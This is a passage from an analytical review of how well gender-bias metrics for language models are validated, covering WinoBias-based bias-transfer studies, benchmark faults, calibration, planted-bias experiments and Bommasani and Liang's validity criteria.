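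## Correlations across occupations within one model

Most people adapt a language model by giving it instructions, which leaves its weights unchanged. Two studies from Apple tested whether a model's gender bias persists after this kind of adaptation. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, reported correlations of at least 0.94 between intrinsic bias and bias in prompted coreference resolution. Sivakumar and colleagues extended the work in 2025. Both teams interpreted the result as evidence for the bias transfer hypothesis, which Steed and colleagues had found little support for when they fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations. The correlations are about as high as the 0.95 for GEST, but they measure a different relationship because each data point is an occupation rather than a model.

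### One metric for two tests

Both studies used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. For the intrinsic test, the researchers gave the model a WinoBias sentence and compared the probabilities of the two occupation names as its continuation. For the prompted test, they asked a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun referred to, with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options in random order. They asked it either on its own (zero-shot) or after three solved examples (few-shot), and ran each version with five random seeds.

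Both tests use the same metric, selection bias, which measures how much more often a model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female. For example, if a model chose the carpenter in 80% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 45% of those with a female one, "carpenter" would have a selection bias of 35 points. A negative value means that the model tends to link the job to women. Scores for single occupations keep their sign, while the aggregate score is the average of the absolute values over all 40 occupations.

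Sivakumar and colleagues then correlated intrinsic and prompted bias across occupations within each model. With both zero-shot and few-shot prompts, r was lowest for Llama 3 70B, at 0.94, and highest for Mistral, at 0.98. They also had Llama 3 8B reason step by step before answering, and r was again 0.98. They write that this prompt gave better aggregate fairness than the others, but their table shows that it had the highest aggregate bias, at 34.41 points, compared with 27.79 for zero-shot and 25.72 for few-shot prompts.

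### What one point stands for

The GEST check calculated r across eleven models, so it measured whether models with high GEST scores also had high WinoBias scores. The Apple studies calculate a separate r for each model across occupations, so r does not compare models such as Llama and Falcon with each other. An r of 0.98 for Llama 3 8B means that the jobs it stereotypes most in the intrinsic test are also the ones it stereotypes most when prompted.

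The two kinds of correlation can differ completely. Let $s_j$ be the direction and strength of the stereotype about occupation $j$, and suppose that the intrinsic and prompted biases of model $m$ are

$$I_{mj} = a_m s_j, \qquad E_{mj} = b_m s_j,$$

where $a_m$ and $b_m$ are positive numbers for how strongly the stereotypes show up in each test. Within every model, r across occupations is exactly 1. Across models, the correlation between the aggregate biases is the correlation between $a_m$ and $b_m$, which can take any value. If three invented models have aggregate intrinsic biases of 20, 30 and 40 points and prompted biases of 30, 20 and 10, r is 1 within each model and −1 across them.

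The Apple experiments with other prompts come close to this in practice, because aggregate bias changed a lot while r often barely moved. Mackraz and colleagues asked the models either to promote gender equality or to embrace "misogyny and gender bias", and r stayed at 0.92 or above in every model. For Llama 3 8B they also varied the number and content of the solved examples. With 3 to 30 examples r was at least 0.97, and Sivakumar and colleagues still found at least 0.90 with up to 100. The largest shifts came from more elaborate prompts:

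| Model | Change to the zero-shot prompt | Aggregate bias, before and after | r with intrinsic bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | Request for a misogynistic answer | 28.23, 39.50 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| Falcon 40B | Neutral placeholders used before the real terms | 28.23, 17.98 | 0.97, 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 anti-stereotypical examples, mostly about the most biased jobs | 27.79, 15.13 | 0.98, 0.91 |
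| Llama 3 8B | Neutral placeholders used before the real terms | 27.79, 5.67 | 0.98, 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | Statement that all workers in a job have the unexpected gender | 9.88, 28.96 | 0.94, −0.80 |

Falcon was more than twice as biased in the first row as in the second, but r was nearly the same. In the third row, Llama 3 8B often reversed its stereotypes on Type 2 sentences, even for carpenters and construction workers. The overall correlation of 0.91 doesn't show these reversals.

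Sivakumar and colleagues treat a lower r as a sign that a prompt has weakened bias transfer, but a lower r is a poor target for a developer. In the last row, r is strongly negative because Llama 3 70B now links male-typed jobs to women, yet the model's aggregate bias has almost tripled. A model whose biases were unrelated to its original ones would have an r of zero and could still treat men and women very differently.

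### The same four models compared with each other

The published aggregate biases also show how well the intrinsic test ranks the models. The comparison below uses few-shot results because the 2025 paper's zero-shot row for Mistral is identical to the one for Llama 3 8B, probably because of a copying error.

| Model | Intrinsic aggregate bias | Few-shot aggregate bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 25.72 |
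| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | 29.15 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 27.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 11.18 |

Across the four models, r is about 0.85 and p is about 0.15 (both recomputed from the table). This correlation is due almost entirely to Llama 3 70B, which is far less biased than the others on both tests. Without it, r is about −0.26. Llama 3 8B has the highest intrinsic bias but only the third-highest bias when prompted.

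Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Mistral and Falcon before instruction tuning. Adding these two base models lowers the recomputed r to 0.63, or to −0.64 without Llama 3 70B. The base version of Mistral had the highest intrinsic bias of all six models (40.87) and the second-lowest few-shot bias (23.48). Six models, two of them earlier versions of two others, are far too few to conclude that the intrinsic test ranks models badly, but nothing in these papers supports reading "r ≥ 0.94" as evidence that it ranks them well.

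### Two hundred points from forty occupations

The researchers calculated each r from 200 points, one for each combination of 40 occupations and five seeds. The seeds changed the order of the answer options and the random choices in the model's output, while the model, occupations and sentences stayed the same. The intrinsic test involves no randomness, so each occupation has the same intrinsic value in all five of its points.

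Treating the 200 points as independent, when they come from repeated seeds on 40 occupations, makes the estimate look more precise than it is. At r = 0.94, the 95% interval is 0.92 to 0.95 for 200 points and 0.89 to 0.97 for 40. Mackraz and colleagues report a p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹¹ for one r of 0.94, which is consistent with about 200 independent points. With 40, it would be around 10⁻¹⁹. Both p-values rule out chance, so the main result holds. The error would matter more for a weaker correlation, because running more seeds on the same occupations would eventually make almost any r significant.

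A better analysis would average the five seeds for each occupation and correlate the 40 averages. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) makes a similar correction in an audit of ten models. The average stereotype score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of a model and another language, but these results were not independent, because all ten models were tested on the same translated sentences. Kumar therefore averaged over the models and treated each test item as one observation. The drop then clearly exceeded the effect of rewording the English items in only three of the seven languages (Hindi, Swahili and Korean).

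The Apple data probably contain fewer than 40 independent observations. Every WinoBias sentence contains two occupations, and when a model chooses one it passes over the other, so the biases of the 40 occupations are not independent of each other.

### Two groups of occupations

In all four models, nearly all of the 20 male-typed and 20 female-typed occupations leaned in the direction of their label. The male-typed occupations therefore have positive biases on both tests and the female-typed occupations negative ones, which produces a high correlation regardless of how the two scores relate within each group.

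Suppose the male-typed jobs average +1 and the female-typed jobs −1 on both measures. Within each group, let the values have a standard deviation of 0.5 on each measure, with no relationship between the two. The difference between the groups contributes 1 to the covariance and 1 to each variance, and the spread within the groups adds 0.25 to each variance but nothing to the covariance. So

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.8.$$

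If the spread is 0.25 instead, r is 0.94, the lowest value either study found with ordinary prompts. We could then use the intrinsic test to learn that the model links carpenters to men and nurses to women, but not whether it stereotypes carpenters more than lawyers.

The metric helps to separate the groups because each sentence pairs a male-typed job with a female-typed one. If a model always names one of the two, a sentence that raises the bias of "carpenter" lowers the bias of "nurse" by the same amount. Any general tendency to follow stereotypes therefore pushes the two groups apart by equal amounts on both tests.

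The spread within the groups may well be larger than 0.25 on this scale. If it is 0.5, a total r of 0.94 requires a correlation of 0.70 within the groups, and a total r of 0.98 requires one of 0.90. Both papers plot the biases of individual occupations, but neither gives separate correlations for male-typed and female-typed jobs, which would show how much the tests agree beyond separating the two groups.

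A related check would compare the intrinsic score with simple predictors. In the example with a spread of 0.5, a variable that is +1 for male-typed jobs and −1 for female-typed ones correlates at 0.89 with the prompted bias. To be worth computing, an intrinsic score should correlate clearly more strongly than that. Researchers could also correlate Llama's intrinsic biases with Falcon's prompted biases. If r stayed near 0.94, the correlation within each model would mostly reflect stereotypes that all the models learned from similar text.

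The same problem is more severe in the second study's results for other kinds of bias. Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the unambiguous questions of BBQ. Instead of selection bias, they measured the share of the model's answers naming a group that were given to negative questions. Age has only two groups in this analysis, old and non-old, so five seeds give ten points in two clusters, and r will be close to 1 or −1 whenever results differ little between seeds. The reported correlation of 0.98 for age shows mainly that the same group scored higher on both tests.

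Socio-economic status, where the questions contrast rich and poor people, had a correlation of 0.99 and may have the same problem. Zero-shot correlations were lower for categories with more groups, at 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The paper presents only the categories with p < 0.05, so these figures probably overstate how well BBQ biases persist in general.

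### Sharing a dataset and a metric

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies failed to find bias transfer partly because they measured intrinsic and downstream bias with different metrics. Cao and colleagues, for example, compared sentence probabilities from StereoSet with a classifier's ratings of generated text. When two such scores disagree, it is unclear whether the bias has changed or the metrics measure different things. A single metric removes this ambiguity, which is an advantage when studying how prompting changes a given model's bias, as Sivakumar and colleagues did.

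The similarity between the two tests is much less of an advantage for predictive validity. The "intrinsic" test already requires the model to resolve coreference, since the model has to favour one of two occupations as the referent of a pronoun. On Type 2 sentences, it favoured the correct occupation 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. The prompted test uses the same sentences, weights and formula. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between two such similar procedures is close to reliability. The BBQ experiment does not answer this objection, because it too uses one score on both sides of the comparison.

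Agreement is lower in studies that use different metrics. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* compared three intrinsic scores (CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and the multilingual test MBE) with WinoBias results for eight LaMini models, which have 61 to 256 million parameters and learned from the outputs of larger models. The intrinsic scores correlated a little better with WinoBias after prompting than after fine-tuning, which fits the idea that prompting preserves more of a model's original bias. With eight models, though, r has to reach 0.71 to be significant, and none of the correlations came close.

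*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, the study of Chilean surnames, is a useful comparison because it tests the correlation across surname pairs as well as across its eight models. It matched elite surnames with common ones in ten pairs and tested whether pairs with a stronger status association also showed more favouritism in decisions. Over the 80 combinations of pair and model, r was 0.07. However, the decision effects were so close to zero that there was little to predict, and the 80 combinations come from only eight models.

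| Study | One point stands for | Same metric on both sides? | How the model was adapted | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings*, WinoBias | A model | No | Fine-tuning | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings*, WinoBias | A model | No | Prompting | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Steed and colleagues, biographies | An occupation in one model | No | Fine-tuning | 0.43 |
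| *Status Association* | A surname pair in one model | No | Prompting | 0.07 |
| Mackraz and colleagues, WinoBias | An occupation in one model, under one seed | Yes | Prompting | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The table cannot isolate the metric's effect, because the studies also differ in models, tasks and units of analysis. It does show that the Apple result differs from the others in more than its use of prompting. The Apple papers attribute the contrast with earlier work mainly to prompting and the better metric, and do not discuss the change in unit of analysis from models to occupations.

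Other results suggest that the choice of test matters a good deal. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) compared bias scores based on word probabilities with scores based on whether a model judges that one sentence follows from another. Across six versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each in three training conditions, the highest R² was 0.328, a correlation of about 0.57 in magnitude.

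*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) measured gender bias on WinoBias in five models before and after adding language errors to the test sentences. At the highest error level, the models' bias scores correlated at 0.99 with their scores on clean text. Across the four models with published BBQ results, gender bias on WinoBias and BBQ correlated at only 0.23 (both correlations recomputed). Four or five models are too few to prove much, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the agreement between scores came from using the same test.

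A stronger version of the Apple design would keep occupations as the data points but change the intrinsic score. For each of the 40 jobs, a researcher could compute how much more likely a model is to predict "he" than "she" in a simple sentence about that job, as Kurita and colleagues did, and correlate this with the same model's selection bias when prompted. For a causal model, the pronoun would have to come after the job. This would test whether an easily computed association score identifies the jobs that a particular model will handle unfairly, which would be useful even if the score cannot rank models.

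Sivakumar and colleagues state that their correlations do not establish causation, yet they recommend correcting bias in the underlying model to stop it from reaching downstream tasks. In Mistral, they found the attention heads (components that determine which earlier words the model draws on) whose activity differed most between stereotyped and unstereotyped pairings. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with its average lowered the intrinsic aggregate bias from 34.06 to 26.95 points. They report only this intrinsic result. Prompting the altered model would have shown whether lowering intrinsic bias also lowers downstream bias.

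### Instruction tuning and newer models

The main results compare two tests of instruction-tuned models, so they do not show whether bias carries over from pre-training. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore repeated the intrinsic test on the base versions of Mistral and Falcon. The occupational biases of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. With instruction tuning, aggregate bias fell from 40.87 to 34.06 points in Mistral but only from 30.93 to 29.46 in Falcon. Falcon became slightly more biased on Type 1 sentences (from 37.96 to 39.73) but less biased on Type 2. Instruction tuning appears to have left the pattern of stereotypes in place, although the same caution about the two groups of jobs applies.

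No one appears to have published a replication of the WinoBias correlations on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026). They prompted OLMo 3 7B, which has public weights for each stage of training, to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. The odds of a female character rose at every stage after pre-training and ended at 3.14 times those of the base model, but carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. As in the Apple studies, the overall level of the scores changed a lot while the differences between occupations largely persisted.

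Gadhia and colleagues' 9,600 stories come from only 30 profiles (15 occupations, each with and without a university degree), so they correctly cluster the standard errors by profile to avoid treating repeated stories as independent evidence. However, they worded the base model's prompt differently from the prompt for the later stages, which may account for part of the first increase.

Other research on recent models suggests that some biases persist through tuning more than others. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examined many kinds of preference in OLMo 3 7B, most of them unrelated to gender. The tuned model was more likely to prefer the same answer as the pre-trained model when the bias persisted across rewordings of the question. Occupational gender stereotypes may be unusually robust in this sense. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), instruction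 tuning generally raised the expertise that models attributed to people but changed little about how they ranked demographic groups, with exceptions such as Gemma 2 9B.

The pattern can also fail to hold within a single model. Kumar found that an item's stereotype score in English correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording in English, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. These single-item scores are much noisier than an occupation's average over the roughly 158 WinoBias sentences that mention it.

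Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, tested seven models on German sentences about 60 occupations. They ranked the occupations by how often a model wrongly gave them a masculine or a feminine pronoun, separately for each grammatical case, such as "er" and "ihn" for "he" and "him". Within each model, the rankings for different cases were not significantly correlated. German nouns and articles usually reveal the person's gender, so a stereotype can be detected only when a model chooses a pronoun that contradicts the grammar. Stereotyping was weak in these tests, and the two groups of jobs that separate clearly in WinoBias were hard to recognise. For example, hairdressers were among the occupations that models most often wrongly treated as male.

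## Evidence other than a correlation with a benchmark

A correlation with WinoBias is only as useful as WinoBias itself. Suppose a new score correlates with WinoBias at $r$, and WinoBias correlates with some real harm at $q$ across the same models. The correlation between the score and the harm must then lie in the range

$$rq \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-q^2)}.$$

GEST's correlation with WinoBias (r) is 0.95. If WinoBias's correlation with the harm (q) were 0.5, an invented figure, GEST's correlation with the harm could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.75. If q were 0.3, the range would be −0.01 to 0.58, so GEST could be unrelated to the harm despite its near-perfect agreement with WinoBias. Nobody has a good estimate of q, so the main grounds for trusting WinoBias are its contents and its agreement with other tests.

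### Faults in the test sentences

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four bias benchmarks pair by pair in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. Four of the researchers listed faults and then looked for them in samples from each benchmark. One StereoSet item, the source of the paper's title, is supposed to test a racial stereotype but opens with a remark about liking salmon.

| Benchmark | Pairs with none of the faults | Pairs with no fault or only basic ones |
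|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, Type 1 | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, Type 2 | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, pairs of sentences | 0% | 9% |

WinoBias did better than the two tests of sentence preference, but the GEST check used only Type 1 sentences, the worse half of the dataset. Some of the faults are trivial. For example, "The cleaner wrote to the manager and ask him for advice" has a grammatical error, but the error is there with either pronoun, so it should hardly affect the gap.

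A wrong answer key does more damage. In "The supervisor berated the accountant for his poor behavior", the key links "his" to the supervisor, although people normally berate others for behaving badly. A coreference system that reads the sentence correctly loses a point. In a check like GEST's, which sorts sentences by the occupation the pronoun refers to, the sentence would go into the wrong group and pull every model's score towards the neutral value of 1. Because all the models are tested on the same faulty sentences, their ranking may barely change, and a correlation across models would not reveal the problem.

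Winogender has a more reliable answer key. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) published it under the same main title as WinoBias, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each of its 120 templates mentions one of 60 occupations and one other person, such as a paramedic and a passenger, and has versions with "he", "she" and "they". Ten online workers judged each of the 720 finished sentences. They gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time, and the majority was right on 718 sentences. A system that changes its answer when "he" becomes "she" is therefore making a mistake that people evidently rarely make. The rule-based system tested in 2018 changed its answer in 68% of the pairs, the feature-based one in 28% and the neural one in 13%.

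### Bias that WinoBias cannot detect

WinoBias covers 40 occupations but only two pronouns. Winogender adds a third, "they", which the neural system linked to the occupation in only 36% of sentences, compared with 87% for "he" and 80% for "she". Rudinger and colleagues point out that "they" can also be plural, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, someone who goes by "they" would fare far worse with this system than a comparison of "he" and "she" alone suggests.

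A system can also show gender bias in sentences without any gendered words. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, wrote sentences like "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", where "they" always refers to the person who is liked or disliked. People use the adjectives in these sentences more often for women. A biased system will resolve "they" correctly more often when the beautiful person is the nurse than when it is the doctor.

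Dawkins trained ten coreference systems, using five sets of word vectors (the original and four debiased versions), each with and without gender-swapped training text. The results for three of them are:

| System | WinoBias gap, in points | SoWinoBias gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Vectors with the gender direction removed | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| The same vectors, plus gender-swapped text | 2.1 | 27.0 |

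Of the ten systems, the one with the smallest gap on WinoBias had the largest gap on SoWinoBias. Across all ten, the sizes of the two gaps correlate at −0.03, or at 0.23 if the WinoBias gaps keep their signs (both recomputed). The sample is small, the systems are built from related vectors, and the SoWinoBias sentences are even more artificial than those in WinoBias. But both tests measure gender bias in trained coreference systems, and they share several occupations. If WinoBias gaps do not predict gaps on such a similar test, a score validated only against WinoBias may not predict them either.

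Another problem is that both benchmarks' sentences have been public since 2018. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that large models have memorised Winogender. A model that has seen the sentences with their answers could have a smaller gap on them than on new text.

### What current models still get wrong

Published WinoBias gaps for the newest frontier models are hard to find. The audit of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2, found that on average they still resolved pronouns in line with stereotypes, but its WinoBias test used at most a few dozen items.

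Other tests of recent models give mixed results. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) had ten models attribute 40 stereotyped phrases to a man or a woman, and compared how often they went against the stereotype in each direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave feminine phrases to men in 31% of cases but masculine phrases to women in only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 7% and 28%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference, with rates of 9% to 12% in both directions. Equal rates do not mean that a model is free of stereotypes, because a model that always followed the stereotype would have a rate of zero in both directions. It would pass this test but probably have a large gap on WinoBias.

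*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) analysed the personas that 12 models generated. Women made up 97% of the nurses from GPT-4, 98% of those from GPT-4o and 86% of those from GPT-5. Yet GPT-4 was one of the two most balanced models when the study added up the differences between men and women over all occupations, so whether it counts as one of the least biased depends on whether one looks at the total or at a single job.

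Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, used WinoBias and Winogender to study how confident models are when they choose between "he" and "she". Human annotators marked the stereotypical pronoun for each sentence. The researchers call a model well calibrated if its choice matches the stereotype in about 80% of the sentences where it is 80% confident, and likewise at other levels. The calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence and its rate of agreement with the stereotype.

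| Model | Calibration error, WinoBias | Calibration error, Winogender | Agreement with the stereotype, WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.157 | 0.086 | 69% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.112 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.193 | 0.099 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 0.240 | 0.131 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.136 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.429 | 0.373 | 51% |

All six models were worse calibrated on WinoBias than on the other benchmark. Their calibration errors on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.97, or 0.81 without Gemma (recomputed). The benchmarks therefore agree closely here, but the researchers applied the same procedure to both.

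The calibration error does not measure bias, however. It would be zero for a model that always chose the stereotypical pronoun with full confidence, and also for one that gave both pronouns a probability of 50% and matched the stereotype half the time. Sabir and colleagues call GPT-J and Falcon3 "the fairest models" on WinoBias because of their low errors, but these two chose the stereotypical pronoun most often. When they adjusted the models' probabilities to improve calibration, agreement with the stereotype rose in all five models for which they give figures, for example from 61% to 76% for Qwen.

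Gemma confidently chose "he" in nearly all sentences, including those where the annotators had marked "she", so its 51% is not a sign of fairness either. In the terms of de Vassimon Manela and colleagues, it has a large skew and little stereotype. A ratio like GEST's, which cancels out a general preference for male words, could make such a model look nearly unbiased.

### Planting a known bias

Because every benchmark has such problems, some researchers have tried to validate scores without one. In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) put a known amount of bias into a model and tested whether a score could recover it.

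They listed eleven male words (such as "he", "father" and "boyfriend") and their ten female counterparts ("her" corresponds to both "him" and "his"), and collected two million sentences for each gender, leaving out any sentence with words from both lists. They then fine-tuned a masked language model on a mixture with a share $m$ of male sentences. They varied $m$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave eleven versions of the model in a known order. An accurate score should put them in that order. They did this for BERT and ALBERT, once with news text and once with books, for 44 models in all.

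To check that they had changed the models, they hid the pronoun in sentences such as "___ is a writer", using jobs without a strong stereotype. The probability of "he" rose with the share of male sentences, and when half the sentences were male, "he" and "she" were about equally likely.

The correlations between the share of male sentences and five intrinsic scores were:

| Score | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books |
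|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun score of Kurita and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StereoSet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

AUL compares the likelihoods of whole sentences without hiding any words, and AULA does the same but gives more weight to the words the model attends to most. Kaneko and colleagues describe the coefficient both as Pearson's and as a rank correlation.

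These values are low for an experiment in which the researchers controlled the bias and varied it from one extreme to the other. With eleven models, r has to be about 0.60 to be significant, and only one of the 20 values reaches or comes close to that. The order of the scores is more consistent, with AULA first and the pronoun score last in all four columns. It also nearly matches the order from an earlier method, which tested whether a score was higher for sentences that more people had judged to be stereotyped. For BERT, the two methods rank their four shared scores in the same order, and for ALBERT they differ only in the order of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

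Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the pronoun score is inaccurate, but I think the experiment is not a fair test of it. Adding male sentences makes "he" more likely whatever the rest of the sentence is about, so the planted bias is mostly skew, which Kurita and colleagues designed their score to remove. If the score works as intended, the correlation should be low. GEST would probably do badly in this experiment for the same reason. To test such scores, researchers would have to keep the numbers of male and female sentences equal and vary how often each gender appears with stereotyped jobs or traits.

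With that change, the method would avoid the confounding by model size and family that affects correlations among published models. The model trained on equal numbers also provides a natural zero point. A score that showed strong bias for that model, or none for a heavily unbalanced one, would have its zero in the wrong place.

A high correlation would show that the score is sensitive to a planted bias, but not that the bias harms anyone, since none of the 44 models performed a task. Kaneko and colleagues themselves warn against choosing a score by these correlations alone.

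### A definition of bias and eight tests

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) propose defining social bias as the difference between observed associations and a set of reference associations. The reference has to be stated because the same text can be biased relative to one reference and unbiased relative to another.

The DivDist framework first measures how strongly a concept such as "nurse" is associated with each social group, for example by counting the passages that link them. It then divides each measurement by the total to get proportions. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between these proportions and the reference proportions.

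Suppose 30 passages in a text link nurses to women and 10 link them to men, giving proportions of 0.75 and 0.25. Each proportion differs from an even split by 0.25, so the bias is 0.50 towards women. If the reference is instead a workforce in which 90% of nurses are women, each proportion differs from it by 0.15, so the bias is 0.30. This bias is towards men because they make up a larger share of nurses in the text than in the workforce.

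Bommasani and Liang built five measures on this framework, for text, word vectors and language models, and put them through eight tests adapted from the social sciences:

| Criterion | What it asks | What they did and found |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Are the results plausible? | Carpenters came out as male and nurses as female. Librarians came out as male in Wikipedia, which mostly covers holders of high office. |
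| Content validity | Does the formula match the definition? | They argue that each step of DivDist corresponds to a part of the definition. |
| Convergent validity | Does the measure agree with credible measures of the same thing? | They trusted no earlier measure, so they compared automatic counts with human judgements for eight jobs (Spearman's coefficient of 0.73 to 0.90). |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict measures of related things? | They compared it with US employment figures. |
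| Hypothesis validity | Is it useful for research? | Seven of eight debiasing results for word vectors showed no reduction in bias by their measure. |
| Consequential validity | Does using it do good? | They point to its adoption in HELM, a suite of tests for language models. |
| Agreement between annotators | Do different people give the same judgements? | Five researchers labelled 40 passages, with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79). |
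| Sensitivity | Are the results stable when details change? | Changing the word lists or formulas gave similar results (Spearman's coefficient of 0.79 or more). |

The evidence is uneven. HELM's adoption of the measure shows that people use it, but doesn't show that using it has done any good. Eight jobs is a small sample for a correlation. But the list makes gaps easy to see, and some of the tests don't need a second measure.

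Checking content validity was particularly useful because it revealed an error without a benchmark. Bommasani and Liang examined the formula of an earlier measure by Manzini and colleagues and found that it adds a word's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman", where a measure of bias should subtract one from the other. As a result, a word equally close to both would get a high score.

### Predicting employment figures

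To test predictive validity, Bommasani and Liang reasoned that biases in people's writing should also appear in whom they hire. They compared the gender bias of 104 occupations in word vectors with official US figures on who did those jobs. One comparison used vectors trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century, and the other used recent vectors and the 2010 census. They also ran older measures from papers led by Bolukbasi, Caliskan, Garg, Manzini and Ethayarajh. All the measures used the same word lists, so any difference in the results comes from the formulas.

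| Measure | Spearman's coefficient, by decade | Spearman's coefficient, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| DivDist | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Garg, with cosines | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Caliskan | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Bolukbasi | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Ethayarajh | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Garg, with distances | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Manzini | −0.65 | 0.19 |

The first column, where DivDist looks best, is weak evidence. It averages over all 104 occupations in each decade, and every coefficient in it is a value that ten data points can produce (recomputed), so each point is a decade. Women's share of employment rose over most of the century, so almost any measure that rose or fell steadily would correlate strongly with it.

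Three older formulas did better than DivDist in the 2010 comparison, which has 104 data points. DivDist has the advantage that it also works for more than two groups. For race, where the only other candidate was Manzini's measure, DivDist's coefficients were 0.84 by decade and 0.37 in 2010, while Manzini's were both negative.

None of these data points is a model, so the results do not show whether the measure can rank language models by bias.

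### Bias or accurate knowledge?

Agreement with the facts is an odd way to validate a measure of bias. If the association between carpenters and men is about as strong in word vectors as in the workforce, the measure may be detecting accurate knowledge of the labour market. Bommasani and Liang can answer that their definition allows for this, since the choice of reference determines what counts as bias. But then agreement with employment figures shows that a measure detects gender associations, not that the associations are unfair.

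In coreference resolution, accurate knowledge and bias can be separated to some extent, because the sentence itself contains evidence about whom the pronoun refers to. Consider "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". Suppose the clause alone makes the physician nine times as likely as the secretary, and that 40% of physicians and 95% of secretaries are women (the 9 and the 40% are invented). A reader who combines the two kinds of evidence correctly gets odds of

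$$9 \times \frac{0.40}{0.95} = 3.8$$

in favour of the physician, or a probability of 79%. With "he" in the sentence, the odds are 9 × 0.60/0.05 = 108, or 99%. The reader gives the right answer both times, so her accuracy shows no gap, although her confidence does.

The result is different if a carpenter replaces the physician. Only 2% of carpenters in the WinoBias figures are women, so the odds with "she" fall to 9 × 0.02/0.95, or about 0.19. The reader's accurate beliefs about the workforce now lead her to the wrong answer, the secretary. In Type 2 sentences, grammar should outweigh any statistics, so a gap there is clearer evidence of a fault.

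The WinoBias score in the GEST check uses pronoun probabilities, which accurate information about employment directly affects. A model that correctly identified who the pronoun referred to and exactly reproduced the employment shares in this example would give odds of "he" to "she" of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for the physician and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 for the secretary. Its score for the pair would be about 28.5, where 1 is neutral. Given the same correlation of 0.95, someone who wants a model to estimate the make-up of a workforce might accept that score, but someone who wants it to write about people without assuming their gender would not.

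The coreference systems of 2018 did not reproduce the employment figures so exactly. Rudinger and colleagues measured, for each occupation, how much more readily a system linked it to female than to male pronouns, and correlated this with women's share of the job and with the share of female mentions in a large collection of web news:

| System | r with employment | r with mentions in text |
|---|---|---|
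| Rule-based | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Feature-based | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Neural | 0.31 | 0.35 |

All three systems' answers matched the gender ratios in the news text more closely than those in the workforce. Women were 38.5% of managers in the official figures but about 5% of the managers mentioned in the text, and none of the systems linked a manager to a female pronoun. Because a system has to choose one person or the other, a moderate imbalance in the world can become total in its answers. A correlation with employment figures does not show this exaggeration, because r does not depend on scale.

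Current models can depart from the employment figures in the opposite direction. Gadhia and colleagues found that women made up a larger share of the workers OLMo 3 invented than of real workers in the same job, except in the most male-dominated occupations, and that the difference grew with each stage of training after pre-training. The model became more biased towards women relative to the workforce, but for a job such as engineer, the same change could count as an improvement relative to an even split. Gadhia and colleagues use the employment figures as a reference point and say that models need not match them.

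### Checking scores against real use

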